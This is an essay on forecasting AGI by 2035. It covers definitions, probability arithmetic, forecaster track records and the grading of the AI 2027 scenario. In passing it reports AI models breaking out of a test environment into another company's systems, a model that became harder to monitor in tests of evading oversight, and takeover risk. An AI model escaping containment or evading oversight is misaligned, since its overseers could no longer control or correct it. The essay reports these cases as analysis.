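# Forecasting AGI by 2035 and a short development window once the core problems are understood

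## What the forecast claims and what would count as AGI by 2035

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that does almost all cognitive work at least as well as skilled humans. Researchers, company heads and professional forecasters regularly predict when it will arrive, and many of their dates fall near 2035. Some argue that a few unsolved research problems hold AGI back, and that a working system will follow within a few years, perhaps sooner, once researchers understand them. If they also expect the system to behave as people want, their forecast becomes "safe AGI by 2035, quickly once the problem is understood". "By 2035" means on or before 31 December 2035, about nine years from now.

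That forecast runs four claims together:

1. AGI arrives by 2035.
2. Core problems are what holds it back. A core problem is a research problem that someone must solve before anyone can build AGI, and that more computing power alone would not solve.
3. The development window is short. The window opens on the understanding date, when researchers know how to solve all the core problems, and it closes when a working AGI exists.
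4. The result is safe: it reliably does what its developers and users legitimately intend, and it does not cause a catastrophe.

AGI could arrive by 2035 without any core problem having to be solved first. 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, an overview that the careers non-profit last updated in October 2026, puts the chance of AGI by 2035 above 50%, mostly because of methods that already work: bigger training runs, more training in reasoning, more thinking time per question and better software around the model. It lists the need for a larger breakthrough as one of several reasons progress might be slower. If the overview is right, there will be no date when the core problems became understood, so the claim about a short development window after that date would not apply.

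The core problems could also be real and the date wrong. Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher, tends to say that the next paradigm in AI is "probably 5 to 25 years" off, according to a collection of predictions from 2025 by the forum writer jessicata. Most of that range lies beyond 2035. A short window does not rescue the date: if the last problem falls in 2045 and a working system follows in 2046, the window was short and AGI still came eleven years late. Nor does an early insight guarantee a short window, since researchers might understand everything they need by 2028 and then spend until 2035 building. (These dates are illustrations.)

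Safety is the most clearly separable from the rest, because AGI could arrive early without being safe. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who spent his career on neural networks, told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that being intelligent and wanting what humans want are very different things. Freedom Bunker's *That's Terrifying* (2026) reports his remark along with a forecast of early but unsafe AGI from Paul Christiano, a safety researcher on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Christiano thinks AI might outstrip humans within 18 months, and he sees a high risk of an AI takeover within three years.

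A few people think building AGI depends on learning to control it. Gordon Worley, in jessicata's collection, gave about 70% odds that researchers would fail to solve "steering" within five years and would therefore be unable to build AGI. On his view, control is itself a core problem, so AGI would need little further work to be safe once it arrived. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. This is some evidence against his view, since developers evidently can build very capable systems that escape their control. It is unclear whether that will remain true up to AGI.

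### Two routes to AGI

The leading AI systems of 2026 are large language models (LLMs), which developers train in two stages. In the first, pretraining, they feed text from the internet into a neural network, which has billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. The network predicts a missing piece of the text, and the training procedure automatically compares the prediction with the actual text and adjusts the parameters slightly to make a better prediction more likely next time. This process repeats over trillions of pieces of data. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model receives a problem with a checkable answer, such as a maths puzzle, and writes out a chain of reasoning. When the answer is right, the training procedure adjusts the parameters to make similar reasoning more likely. An older variant rewards answers that human raters find helpful. According to 80,000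 Hours, reinforcement learning now uses most of the computing power in training, up from a tiny fraction in 2024.

The current-methods route reaches AGI by extending current models and training methods, while the new-insight route first needs a research idea that they lack. Much of the dispute between the two is about work that can't be checked quickly. Reinforcement learning does well where a program can grade the answer, but no program can grade a decision about what to build or a year spent running a project with difficult colleagues. 80,000 Hours finds that training on checkable tasks carries over at least somewhat to tasks that are hard to check, and adds that an AI can do some of the grading because judging a strategy is easier than devising one. For the opposite view, it cites the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who argues that AI will not learn most jobs until it can keep learning after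 release and learn from far fewer examples, and that both need a bigger breakthrough.

*Что будет после AGI* (2026) summarises an essay by Tim Genewein of Google DeepMind, who lists continual learning, models of the outside world, decision-making and the invention of new concepts among the weaknesses of current systems. He reports that experts do not agree on whether developing existing architectures can fix them. The essay is about the path from AGI to superintelligence (AI far better than the best humans at essentially all cognitive work), so a reader could accept his whole list and still expect AGI to arrive before these weaknesses are fixed.

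An early date also does not show which route to AGI a forecaster expects. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, now predicts AGI in 2028 or 2029, but according to 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l’arrivée de l’AGI dès 2028* (2026), his company still has several technical limits to overcome.

### Where 2035 comes from

The 2035 date comes largely from counting forward a round number of years. In the statements that jessicata gathered from 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, called the remaining problems difficult but tractable and said that, when he averaged over the possibilities, AGI felt about "a decade" away. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, expected strong AGI in five to ten years. Counted from 2025, these forecasts give 2030 to 2035. Hassabis had said "as soon as 10 years" in autumn 2024, which gives 2034. The policy writer Dean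 Ball instead gave calendar years, 2029 to 2035, for the first systems that excel where current LLMs fall short.

A forecast of "a decade" deserves suspicion because people tend to round their estimates. The phrase often stands for a wide range of possibilities that the speaker has not laid out, and Karpathy openly said he was averaging. The forecast date can also shift. If someone says "ten years" in 2025 and again in 2026, the date has moved from 2035 to 2036, perhaps without anyone noticing.

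A forecast that AGI is always about ten years away can be coherent. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 6.7% chance of arriving in any year in which it has not yet arrived. The chance of it arriving within ten years is then 50% (1 − 0.933^10 ≈ 0.5), and stays at 50% each year until it arrives. But this forecast implies that another year of research brings AGI no closer, so anyone who believes that researchers are working through a few remaining problems can't consistently hold it.

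One way to test a forecast is to record the calendar year it gives for AGI and check whether that year stays the same as time passes. The year may change when new evidence arrives, and it should move a little later if the early years of the forecast pass without AGI. But it should not keep moving in the same direction year after year because, according to FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?*, a good forecaster should not be able to predict the direction of the next revision.

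Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, has kept the same date while becoming more confident in it. He gave AGI a 50% chance by 2028, and in November 2026 he raised that to 65%, Inc. Russia reports. Hassabis cut his estimate sharply between autumn 2024 and January 2025, to three to five years, and has held fairly steady since. In May 2026, NDTV reported his estimate as 2029 or 2030, about a year later than his October figure. The crowd forecast on the website Metaculus has moved back by about 18 months. Its users once expected "weakly general AI", defined by a fairly modest set of tests, on 18 October 2025, according to Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*. A later copy of Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) gives 19 April 2027.

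The better-documented forecasters have moved their dates in both directions. FutureSearch compared people who had published two or more dated estimates under roughly the same definition. Most moved their estimates nearer between 2023 and 2025, most of those who revised during 2025 moved them later, and everyone who revised between January and April 2026 moved them nearer again. That trend has since continued. The blogger thezvi recounts in *Quickly, There's No Time* that by November 2026 Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project had moved his date for a superhuman AI researcher from about 2030 to 2027. Forecasters seem to be reacting to news rather than always placing AGI a decade away, so a 2035 forecast made in 2025 may be out of date. Karpathy said in October 2025 that AI agents would need another decade to work properly. Two months later he tried new ones and wrote that he had never felt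 so far behind as a programmer. This was not a retraction of his ten-year estimate for AGI, but it shows that the estimate had little support.

A forecast date also needs a probability. A forecaster whose median date is 2035 gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by then. Published medians can also be conditional. In the survey behind the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from spring 2026, the median expert named 2050, but only on the assumption that AGI comes before 2100, which the same panel thought 80% likely. Without that assumption, the date with even odds moves to the later 2050s. The panel's conditional chance of AGI by 2039 was 25%, so the overall chance is about 20% (0.8 times 25%), and the chance by 2035 is lower still. Multiplying one panel median by another is rough, but the result is closer to the question of AGI by 2035 than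 the headline year is.

### Fixing the event

People in the field often mean different things by their "timelines". According to thezvi, these include the first system with a given ability, the first large effect on the physical world, the moment when AI takes over AI research, and the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome. AGI itself also has several definitions. One requires AI to do almost all cognitive work. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and proven forecasters, uses a stricter test based on occupations. Metaculus runs two questions, one for a weak version of AGI and one for the full version. 80,000 Hours suggests a revenue threshold, reasoning that AI earning that much would be close to doing most remote work.

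GPT-6 Astra is a good test case for what would count as AGI. OpenAI released it on 3 September 2026, and its president, Greg Brockman, ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". The company has since released a newer model, Astra 6.2, which the blogger The Random Archivist discusses in *2027*, but the debate has been about the September model.

| Definition | What must be true | Does GPT-6 Astra meet it? |
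|---|---|---|
| Almost all cognitive work | The system does almost all cognitive work at least as well as skilled humans | No |
| Forecasting Research Institute | A system on sale outperforms the 90th-percentile professional of 2025 in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour | No, by a wide margin |
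| Metaculus, weak version | One unified system passes a Turing test, scores 90% on sentences that need common sense to interpret, reaches the 75th percentile in SAT maths, and learns the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* in under 100 hours of play | Perhaps most of it |
| Metaculus, full version | One unified system passes a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio, and meets further criteria that include robotics | No |
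| Revenue | Frontier AI earns about $10 trillion a year | No: about $100 billion |

AI scores on cognitive work are impressive but clearly short of AGI. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that Astra scored 72.6% on a test of operating a computer, 59.3% on realistic office tasks and 41.4% on automating multi-step workflows. Test-makers pick hard tasks, so these scores don't measure performance on ordinary office work. The bigger gap is reliability over time. As of September 2026, the best models succeeded four times out of five on tasks in software and related fields that take a skilled person about three hours, but most professional jobs consist of projects that run for weeks or years.

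Brockman could still believe what he said, because OpenAI's charter has a looser standard than "almost all" work. It defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reports that he presented the claim as a personal belief and left users to judge. The launch materials made no formal claim. Days earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called AGI "a very poorly defined term", according to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*. Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* reports that when Huang also declared AGI, the researcher Gary Marcus objected that he had given no definition. Marcus has a ten-point definition, and by his count Astra meets one or two of the points.

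Benchmark scores can depend heavily on the test conditions. ARC-AGI-3 places a system in unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions. The same model, Astra, scored 99.9% with a setup that let it keep its reasoning from one move to the next, and 62.7% on the standard setup, which doesn't let any model do so. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, says that even saturating it would not prove AGI, because closed puzzles leave out the real world's open-endedness, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*.

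The occupational test is far harder to pass because it covers every profession, so failing at just one is enough to withhold the label. The weak Metaculus tests are oddly easy by comparison, yet the original wording of Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised* called a system that passed them AGI outright. Present models are close to passing, and the business professor Ethan Mollick names an old Atari game as the one milestone left, according to gentic.news' *The Threshold of Weak AGI*. Models will probably pass that milestone soon, given that Anthropic's Fable 5 model has finished a *Pokémon* title in 50 hours from the screen image alone. A less obvious obstacle is that the SAT test allows fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data. Any model trained on much of the internet has very likely seen more, so on a strict reading a system could fail for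 reasons unrelated to ability, though on a lenient reading a credible statement from the developer is enough to settle the question.

Adding robotics does not fix this. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* criticizes Metaculus's definition as too strict, because robots lag behind software, and too loose, because it includes no long projects or new scientific insight. A system might meet the definition and still be unable to do most remote jobs. The revenue threshold avoids relying on exams, since customers would not pay trillions for a system that could only pass tests. But revenue lags behind ability, competition can push prices down even as AI does more of the work, and a system that its developer keeps in-house earns nothing. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher in jessicata's collection, instead defines AGI as AI that can replace humans more cheaply in the majority of jobs, with more powerful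 jobs counting for more, a definition Astra also does not meet.

The 24 years between Brockman's date of 2026 and the experts' date of 2050 overstate how much the definition of AGI alone moves the date, because the people differ as well as the definitions. Hassabis, for example, has both a demanding standard and an early date. He proposes what Kanchwala, in *'It's Soon'*, calls the Einstein Test, which Hassabis earlier described as arriving at relativity from what Einstein knew at the time.

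Comparing milestones is cleaner when the forecaster is held fixed. Lifland's 2025 model put an automated coder in May 2031 (when a company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for that work), a superhuman AI researcher in March 2032 and superintelligence in July 2034. Metaculus users put the weak version of general AI in April 2027, while two copies of the full question, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) and another from Metaculus, show April 2030 and November 2031. The copies date from different times, so the gap of three to five years is approximate. For one person or one crowd, the choice of milestone shifts the forecast by a few years, which is much less than the disagreement between people but enough to move a median of 2033 past the end of 2035.

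### What "safe" adds

None of the definitions in the table mentions safety. A system could meet all of them and then ignore its instructions, and every AGI question would still resolve as "yes". Forecasters also can't assume that safety improves as scores rise. Fried reports that OpenAI acknowledged Astra was harder to monitor than earlier models in tests of whether it could evade oversight, and that the company called the decline serious. OpenAI then abandoned the planned release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns.

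The forecast date of AGI can depend on whether a system has to be released to count. The Forecasting Research Institute counts only systems on sale, and Metaculus requires a public announcement. If a developer built AGI in 2034 but withheld it as too dangerous, the Institute's question would stay open, while a forecaster who counts unreleased systems would say AGI had arrived.

A forecast that leaves "safe" undefined cannot be scored. If AGI arrives in 2033 and does its work well, but many copies of it break into a bank in its second year, an optimist can call this an early fault, a pessimist can call it a failure of control, and both can claim to have been right. To prevent that, the forecaster has to say in advance how large a failure counts, who decides whether the system or a malicious user caused it, and how long the system must run without such a failure. The duration matters because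 safety, unlike arrival, is partly the absence of failures over a period, so nobody can observe it on the day of release.

A bet on AGI by 2035 could use the following terms, with thresholds that are only illustrative. The bet pays out if, on or before 31 December 2035, an AI system exists, released or not, that a panel named beforehand judges able to do 95% of the cognitive tasks in a fixed sample of occupations as well as a skilled worker. A bet on safe AGI would also require that outside evaluators examine the system before wide use and that, in the first twelve months of wide use, no incident kills more than 100 people or costs more than $10 billion because the system acted against the legitimate intentions of its developers and users. The system would therefore have to be in wide use by the end of 2034 for the bet on safe AGI to pay out by the end of 2035.

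## Reading and weighing published forecasts

Few forecasters publish a probability of AGI by the end of 2035. More often they give a median date, sometimes with a condition, for an event that is not quite AGI. Converting that date into a probability for 2035 takes some arithmetic and usually a guess, and the result is only as reliable as the forecaster.

### Turning a median date into a chance by 2035

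The Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 survey of an expert panel is a good worked example because the Institute published more than a median. The panel thought AGI was 80% likely to come before 2100. Assuming it does, they put the chance of AGI at 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying by 80% gives overall chances of 20%, 40% and 60% for those years.

The chance by 2035 must be lower than 20%, and how much lower depends on how quickly the probability builds up in the early years. If it builds up evenly from zero in mid-2026 to 25% at the end of 2039, 9.5 of those 13.5 years will have passed by the end of 2035, so the conditional chance is 17.6% and the overall chance is about 14%. But someone who expects AGI around 2050 probably thinks 2028 is less likely than 2038. A lognormal curve (a bell curve drawn on the logarithm of the waiting time) has that shape, and fitting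 one to the panel's 25% and 50% points gives about 11% overall. The panel's figure for 2035 is therefore roughly 11–14%.

The Institute got that figure by asking when more than half of its panellists would agree that AGI exists under its strict occupational definition. That agreement will probably come some time after the system does. The same experts would presumably give a higher probability for AGI defined as a system that can do almost all cognitive work.

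Multiplying two panel medians gives only an approximate answer, because the Institute calculated the median for each question separately, and the expert in the middle on one question may not be in the middle on the other. Suppose three experts put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 50%, 80% and 99%, and the chance of AGI by 2050, if it comes this century, at 50%, 20% and 90%, respectively. The medians are 80% and 50%, whose product is 40%. But the experts' own overall chances by 2050 are 25%, 16% and 89%, so the true median is 25%. If the first two experts swapped their answers about 2050, the same expert would be the most doubtful on both questions, and the true median would be 40%. The gap can be large when experts disagree a lot, and *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), which describes the panel's first surveys, attributes about half of all the variation in the panel's forecasts to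 disagreement between experts. Multiplying each expert's two answers before taking the median avoids this problem.

Some of the panel's percentages are estimates of what share of the panellists would pick a given scenario. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* describes how readers mistook these estimates for the probability of the scenario. A forecaster who answers "25%" may be nearly certain that a quarter of the panel will pick the scenario, while thinking the scenario itself very unlikely.

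Other forecasts are conditional on what people do. Since August 2026, AI Futures Project has forecast what happens if AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. To use such a forecast for 2035, a reader has to account for the chance that people slow development down. As an example with invented numbers, if AGI by 2035 is 90% likely without a slowdown and 60% likely with one, and a slowdown has a 30% chance, the overall probability is 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 60% = 81%. The condition is worth taking seriously now that OpenAI has abandoned one release over safety concerns.

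### The forecasts at the end of November 2026

The biggest recent change came on 10 November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026). They now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, meaning roughly that a company would rather have AI and no human researchers than the best human researchers and no AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks will arrive before 2028. This milestone is somewhat harder than AGI, which only has to match skilled humans. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown.

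A report from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, influenced them most. METR estimated that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The blogger thezvi agrees that dates should move earlier but puts the chance of the superhuman researcher arriving in 2027 at under 50%, and worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline.

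Toby Ord, who studies AI governance at Oxford, is much less sure that anything decisive is close. He told Wiblin (2026) in July that his median for transformative AI is 2038. His definition is demanding, requiring that the system could take over the world if it wanted to and that science and technology are advancing at least twice as fast as before. His range is very wide. He can't rule out that it arrives in nine months, and he thinks the late 2030s or beyond are quite possible. Much of his uncertainty comes from not knowing whether the remaining progress requires many small tweaks, which current models may manage, or rare creative ideas, which they have not yet shown they can produce.

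In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander gives a 25% chance that AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, a 50% chance by 2034 and a 75% chance by 2045. He thinks AI is already clever enough in a sense but lacks reliability and awareness of its situation, both of which seem to be improving. His later dates allow for a shortage of computing power around 2028, AI failing to learn continuously on the job, and his being "fundamentally wrong about everything".

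Company heads rarely give probabilities. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in January 2026 that, if the trend continues, AI will be better than humans at essentially everything within a few years, and by July Sam Altman was saying "We are, like, in the singularity now", according to 80,000 Hours. Neither statement can be converted into a probability. Nor can the last prediction in the investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026*, which is "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, points out that this prediction comes without a definition, so nobody will be able to grade it fairly in a year.

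The table below lists forecasts from the lowest chance of AGI by 2035 to the highest. Benjamin Todd, who wrote the 80,000 Hours overview, and the researcher Ege Erdil gave figures for 2035 or for ten years ahead. The other entries in the last column are calculated from the published dates and depend on a guess about the shape of each forecast's probability distribution.

| Forecaster and date | What is forecast | Published figures | Chance by the end of 2035 |
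|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, expert panel, April–May 2026 | Most panellists agree that AI on sale beats top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 80% before 2100; if so, 25% by 2039 and 50% by 2050 | 11–14% |
| AI Impacts, survey of published researchers, 2023 | AI does every task better or more cheaply than humans | 25% by about 2032, 50% by 2047 | About 30% |
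| Ege Erdil, 2025 | Full automation of remote work | About 30% within ten years | About 30% |
| Toby Ord, July 2026 | AI that could take over the world, with science moving twice as fast | 50% by 2038 | About 40% |
| Benjamin Todd, October 2026 | AI does almost all cognitive tasks better than humans | Above 50% by 2035 | Above 50% |
| Scott Alexander | AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034, 75% by 2045 | About 52% |
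| Metaculus, full version, February 2026 | One system passes four tests, including robotics | 25% by 2029, 50% by 2033 | 55–60% |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, if nobody deliberately slows down | 35–65% before 2028 | Well above 35–65% |
| Shane Legg, November 2026 | AGI | 65% by 2028 | Above 65% |

Definitions explain part of the spread, since the panel at the top of the table uses the most demanding one. They can't explain all of it, because Ord's definition is arguably more demanding than the panel's, yet the probability he gives is about three times as high.

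The AI Impacts survey of researchers is old, and the answers depended heavily on the wording. Respondents gave even odds that AI could do every task by 2047. When they were asked about automating every occupation, the median answer was only a 20% chance by 2079, according to 80,000 Hours, although an occupation consists of tasks. The median respondent also gave AI a 25% chance of doing every task by the early 2030s, but a 5% chance of doing an AI researcher's job by 2033. Those estimates can't both be right, because an AI researcher's job is also made up of tasks.

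The rows are also less independent than they look. Alexander says he mostly defers to AI Futures Project's dates and favours Eli Lifland's later dates over Daniel Kokotajlo's earlier ones. Lifland's dates have moved by several years since the spring. Kokotajlo set one of his model's main inputs partly by deferring to Lifland and another forecaster, Ryan Greenblatt. Treating these forecasts as independent would count some judgements twice.

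### What happened to earlier forecasts

AGI has not happened, so forecasters' track records cover only nearer events. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored the last 18 months of these forecasts from AI experts, company heads, the general public, superforecasters (people with outstanding records on geopolitical questions), and himself. Many of the numbers come from the Institute's panel, which he joined in August 2025.

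| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026, well above the average panellist | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours in April 2026 |
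| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | Over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024: about 2054 | OpenAI claimed one in September 2026 |

Superforecasters and the public underestimated the pace of AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company heads were the main group that was too optimistic, and only slightly. Todd suggests that when they said something would happen in six months, listeners should have expected it in six to 18 months.

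The largest miss is on mathematics. The researchers had in mind something like the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions with a $1 million award for each, and the Institute's panel gave AI a 60% chance of solving one by 2040. OpenAI's claimed solution concerns the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, and full validation could take years. On 20 November the mathematician Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had produced with Claude. The original version was more than 17 million lines long, in a language that lets a computer check each step. By 27 November, Inc. Russia reports, Andrew Sutherland of MIT had finished a series of independent technical checks, and the proof had passed all the main ones. The institute that awards the prize has not yet recognised it. If either result stands, the researchers' median was about 28 years too late.

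Todd gives two reasons why his own forecasts were too slow, and they probably apply to other people too. Progress sped up in 2024, but in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster rate would last, so he often forecast a rate about halfway between the old one and the new one. The faster rate lasted. He also misread low benchmark scores. On many benchmarks, a rise from 2% to 4% reflects about as much improvement as a rise from 10% to 20%, so a model that has just doubled a very low score is improving much faster than it appears to be.

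His scoring is slightly biased towards finding that forecasts were too slow, because an event forecast for the end of 2026 can happen in July, but nobody can say the forecast was too fast until the year is over. With only two months of the year left, the effect is small, and it can't account for errors of three years or more. Forecasters were also right about some slower changes, and most correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

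Other graders found the opposite error. jessicata graded predictions about 2025 and found that most of them overestimated AI:

- Elon Musk said in 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025.
- Amodei said in 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months.
- The programmer Victor Taelin offered to bet up to $100,000 that his company would have AGI by the end of 2025, by which he meant an algorithm as good as he is at proving theorems in a proof assistant.
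- Aidan McLau gave 60% odds that OpenAI's "o" series of models would solve a Millennium problem in 2025.

All of these forecasts failed in jessicata's reading, though McLau's looks less foolish now that OpenAI has claimed such a solution, about nine months after his deadline.

The two sets of results are compatible because they sample different people. Bold predictions about the next year come mostly from people who expect a lot to happen in it, as jessicata acknowledges. The Institute put the same questions to everyone on its panel, including people with no bold prediction to make. The panel is therefore better evidence of how a typical informed person errs, and it suggests that such people underestimate the speed of progress. Jessicata's list is more relevant to judging a confident public statement that AGI is a year away, and such statements have a poor record.

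### Grading *AI 2027*

In April 2025 the AI Futures team published *AI 2027*, a scenario that describes the following years almost month by month and ends with superintelligence. It is unusually easy to check because it gives specific numbers for revenue, computing power and much else. The team grades it by comparing the actual pace of progress with the scenario's pace. If the scenario places an event at 12 months and it happens at 16, progress is running at 75% of the scenario's speed.

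In August 2026, AI Futures Project estimated that overall progress was running at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. The scenario correctly predicted that early 2026 would be about the automation of coding, and its prediction that Chinese models would trail the best American ones by about six months was close. It wrongly predicted that the Chinese government would merge the country's AI projects in mid-2026, and it overestimated security at the leading laboratories. It also underestimated revenue. Todd notes that it had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

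A single percentage can combine very different results. The team's previous grade was about 65%, but a critic writing at Second Thoughts pointed out that it mostly reflected benchmark scores and data-centre construction. AI's speed-up of software research, which drives the whole scenario, was only 17% of what the team had predicted. Yet in November, Lifland and colleagues concluded from METR's report that AI's contribution to the pace of progress was five months *ahead* of the scenario. The speed-up may have arrived that suddenly, but it is at least as likely that nobody can measure it well, since METR itself would not be surprised by a total acceleration anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

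The grade is also limited because it so far covers only the early part of *AI 2027*, which mostly extends trends. The team has shown that it can do that well. The controversial predictions, that AI takes over AI research and progress becomes explosive, are for later dates and can't be graded yet. The scenario's date was roughly the year the team thought most likely, which was earlier than the team's median.

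### From benchmarks to AGI

If forecasters expected progress on FrontierMath three years too late, that doesn't necessarily mean their AGI dates are also three years too late, because the benchmark doesn't test everything AGI would require. Benchmarks favour work that can be checked quickly, where training is most effective, so AI can improve faster on them than on the rest of a job.

The length of task AI can complete can vary greatly with the success rate required. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would succeed half the time on software tasks that take a person years or decades, provided that the work is easy to check and needs few new ideas. For a 90% success rate, he expected the length to be more like hours or days. Forecasters could reach very different dates for AGI depending on which figure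 they use to measure what AI can do.

Ramez Naam uses company data to make the sceptical case in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026). Figures released by OpenAI and Google on their own staff's use of AI show that the tasks it handles reliably are far shorter than METR's benchmark implies. The gap is also widening, because the length of real research task that AI could complete 80% of the time inside OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's chart would predict. This is hard to reconcile with the METR report that persuaded Lifland and his colleagues. The difference may partly be due to which companies each side studied, since METR's estimate is for Anthropic and Naam uses little or no Anthropic data because the company has not released any of comparable detail.

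Mathematics is the best counterexample to the sceptics. Todd gave AI only a 7% chance of solving a Millennium problem by the end of 2027, partly because he expected a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and producing new insights. That gap turned out to be much smaller than he thought. But a proof is easy to check even when it is hard to find, so success in mathematics does not settle how well AI will do at work that no one can check quickly.

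Ord also points out that a new superintelligence may lack the experience for senior jobs. He compares it to a brilliant new graduate, who would be the best applicant for any entry-level job but not ready to run Apple. Reaching a senior level might take anywhere from six months to 20 years, depending on the job. This matters a great deal for the Institute's occupational test, but much less for Alexander's definition, which exempts a tenth of knowledge-work jobs. So the panel's record of underestimating benchmark progress is a reason to move its AGI date earlier, but the benchmarks can't show by how much.

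### Who makes forecasts, and why

Company heads have reasons to give early dates for AGI. They need to raise money and recruit people, and few would run an AGI company if they thought AGI was 50 years away. But they see the next generation of models before anyone else. 80,000 Hours concludes that they have been among the most accurate forecasters of recent progress despite being too optimistic, and Todd's scoring supports this.

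Todd's rule of thumb, that things take between one and three times as long as the heads of AI companies say, can be applied to their AGI dates. In January 2025, Amodei expected "powerful capabilities" in two to three years, which the rule turns into a range from January 2027 to January 2034, before the end of 2035. The rule comes from claims about the next few months, so applying it to a decade is a big leap. Still, a reader who thinks AGI will not come by 2035 has to believe that the heads are wrong by more than a factor of three, a larger error than they have generally made.

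A sharper test will come soon, because in 2025 Anthropic officially predicted AI that matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* tried to make this prediction falsifiable and judged it unlikely to come true, but gave the company some credit for making a prediction at all.

Other groups are self-selected in less obvious ways. Metaculus users choose which questions to answer, and those who answer questions about AGI tend to be unusually interested in AI. The same is true of Samotsvety, a team of elite forecasters who in 2023 gave AGI about a 28% chance by 2030. People who believe AGI is near are also more likely to make a career of forecasting it, as the AI Futures team has. This self-selection doesn't make their forecasts wrong, but it makes early dates more common among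 published forecasts than they would be in a random sample of well-informed people.

Surveys of published researchers reduce this problem, but someone who works on one type of algorithm may have no special skill at judging the whole field. The researchers' past forecasts suggest as much. In 2022, they thought AI would not write simple Python code until about 2027. A year later they said 2025, even though AI could arguably do it already.

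Superforecasters, by contrast, have proven forecasting skill but know less about AI. In 2022, a group of 33 gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2048, using Metaculus's definition. The superforecasters on the Institute's 2026 panel gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and a median date of 2047 if it does arrive by then, which implies roughly a 40% chance by 2047. This estimate is much higher than the 2022 one, even though the panel used a different and arguably harder definition. Superforecasters proved their skill on questions that resolve within months, and it is unclear how well it transfers to an event with no precedent.

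Forecasters also differ in how much time they spend. The Institute's experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of its first surveys, which covered several questions. The AI Futures team has worked on little else for years. The extra time doesn't guarantee accuracy, but it has let the team write out its reasoning, so others can find the mistakes.

### Repeated revisions

The AI Futures team publishes its revisions and the reasons for them. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. One reason was that the task lengths METR measures were doubling about every four months, not every five and a half as the team had assumed. Kokotajlo also reduced the length of the tasks he thought an automated coder would need to complete reliably, from three years of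 a person's work to one, because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him.

In August the team barely changed its dates and said it felt somewhat more confident. By then it had three ways of estimating when an automated coder would arrive, based on task length, how much AI speeds up programmers, and company revenue, and all three gave similar answers. Less than three months later it brought its dates forward sharply. Even the most aggressive version of the August model had given less than a 4% chance to the acceleration that the team now infers from METR's report. The agreement between the three methods was weaker evidence than it seemed, because the same people chose the inputs to all of them. The team said at the time that it might have leaned subconsciously towards its existing views.

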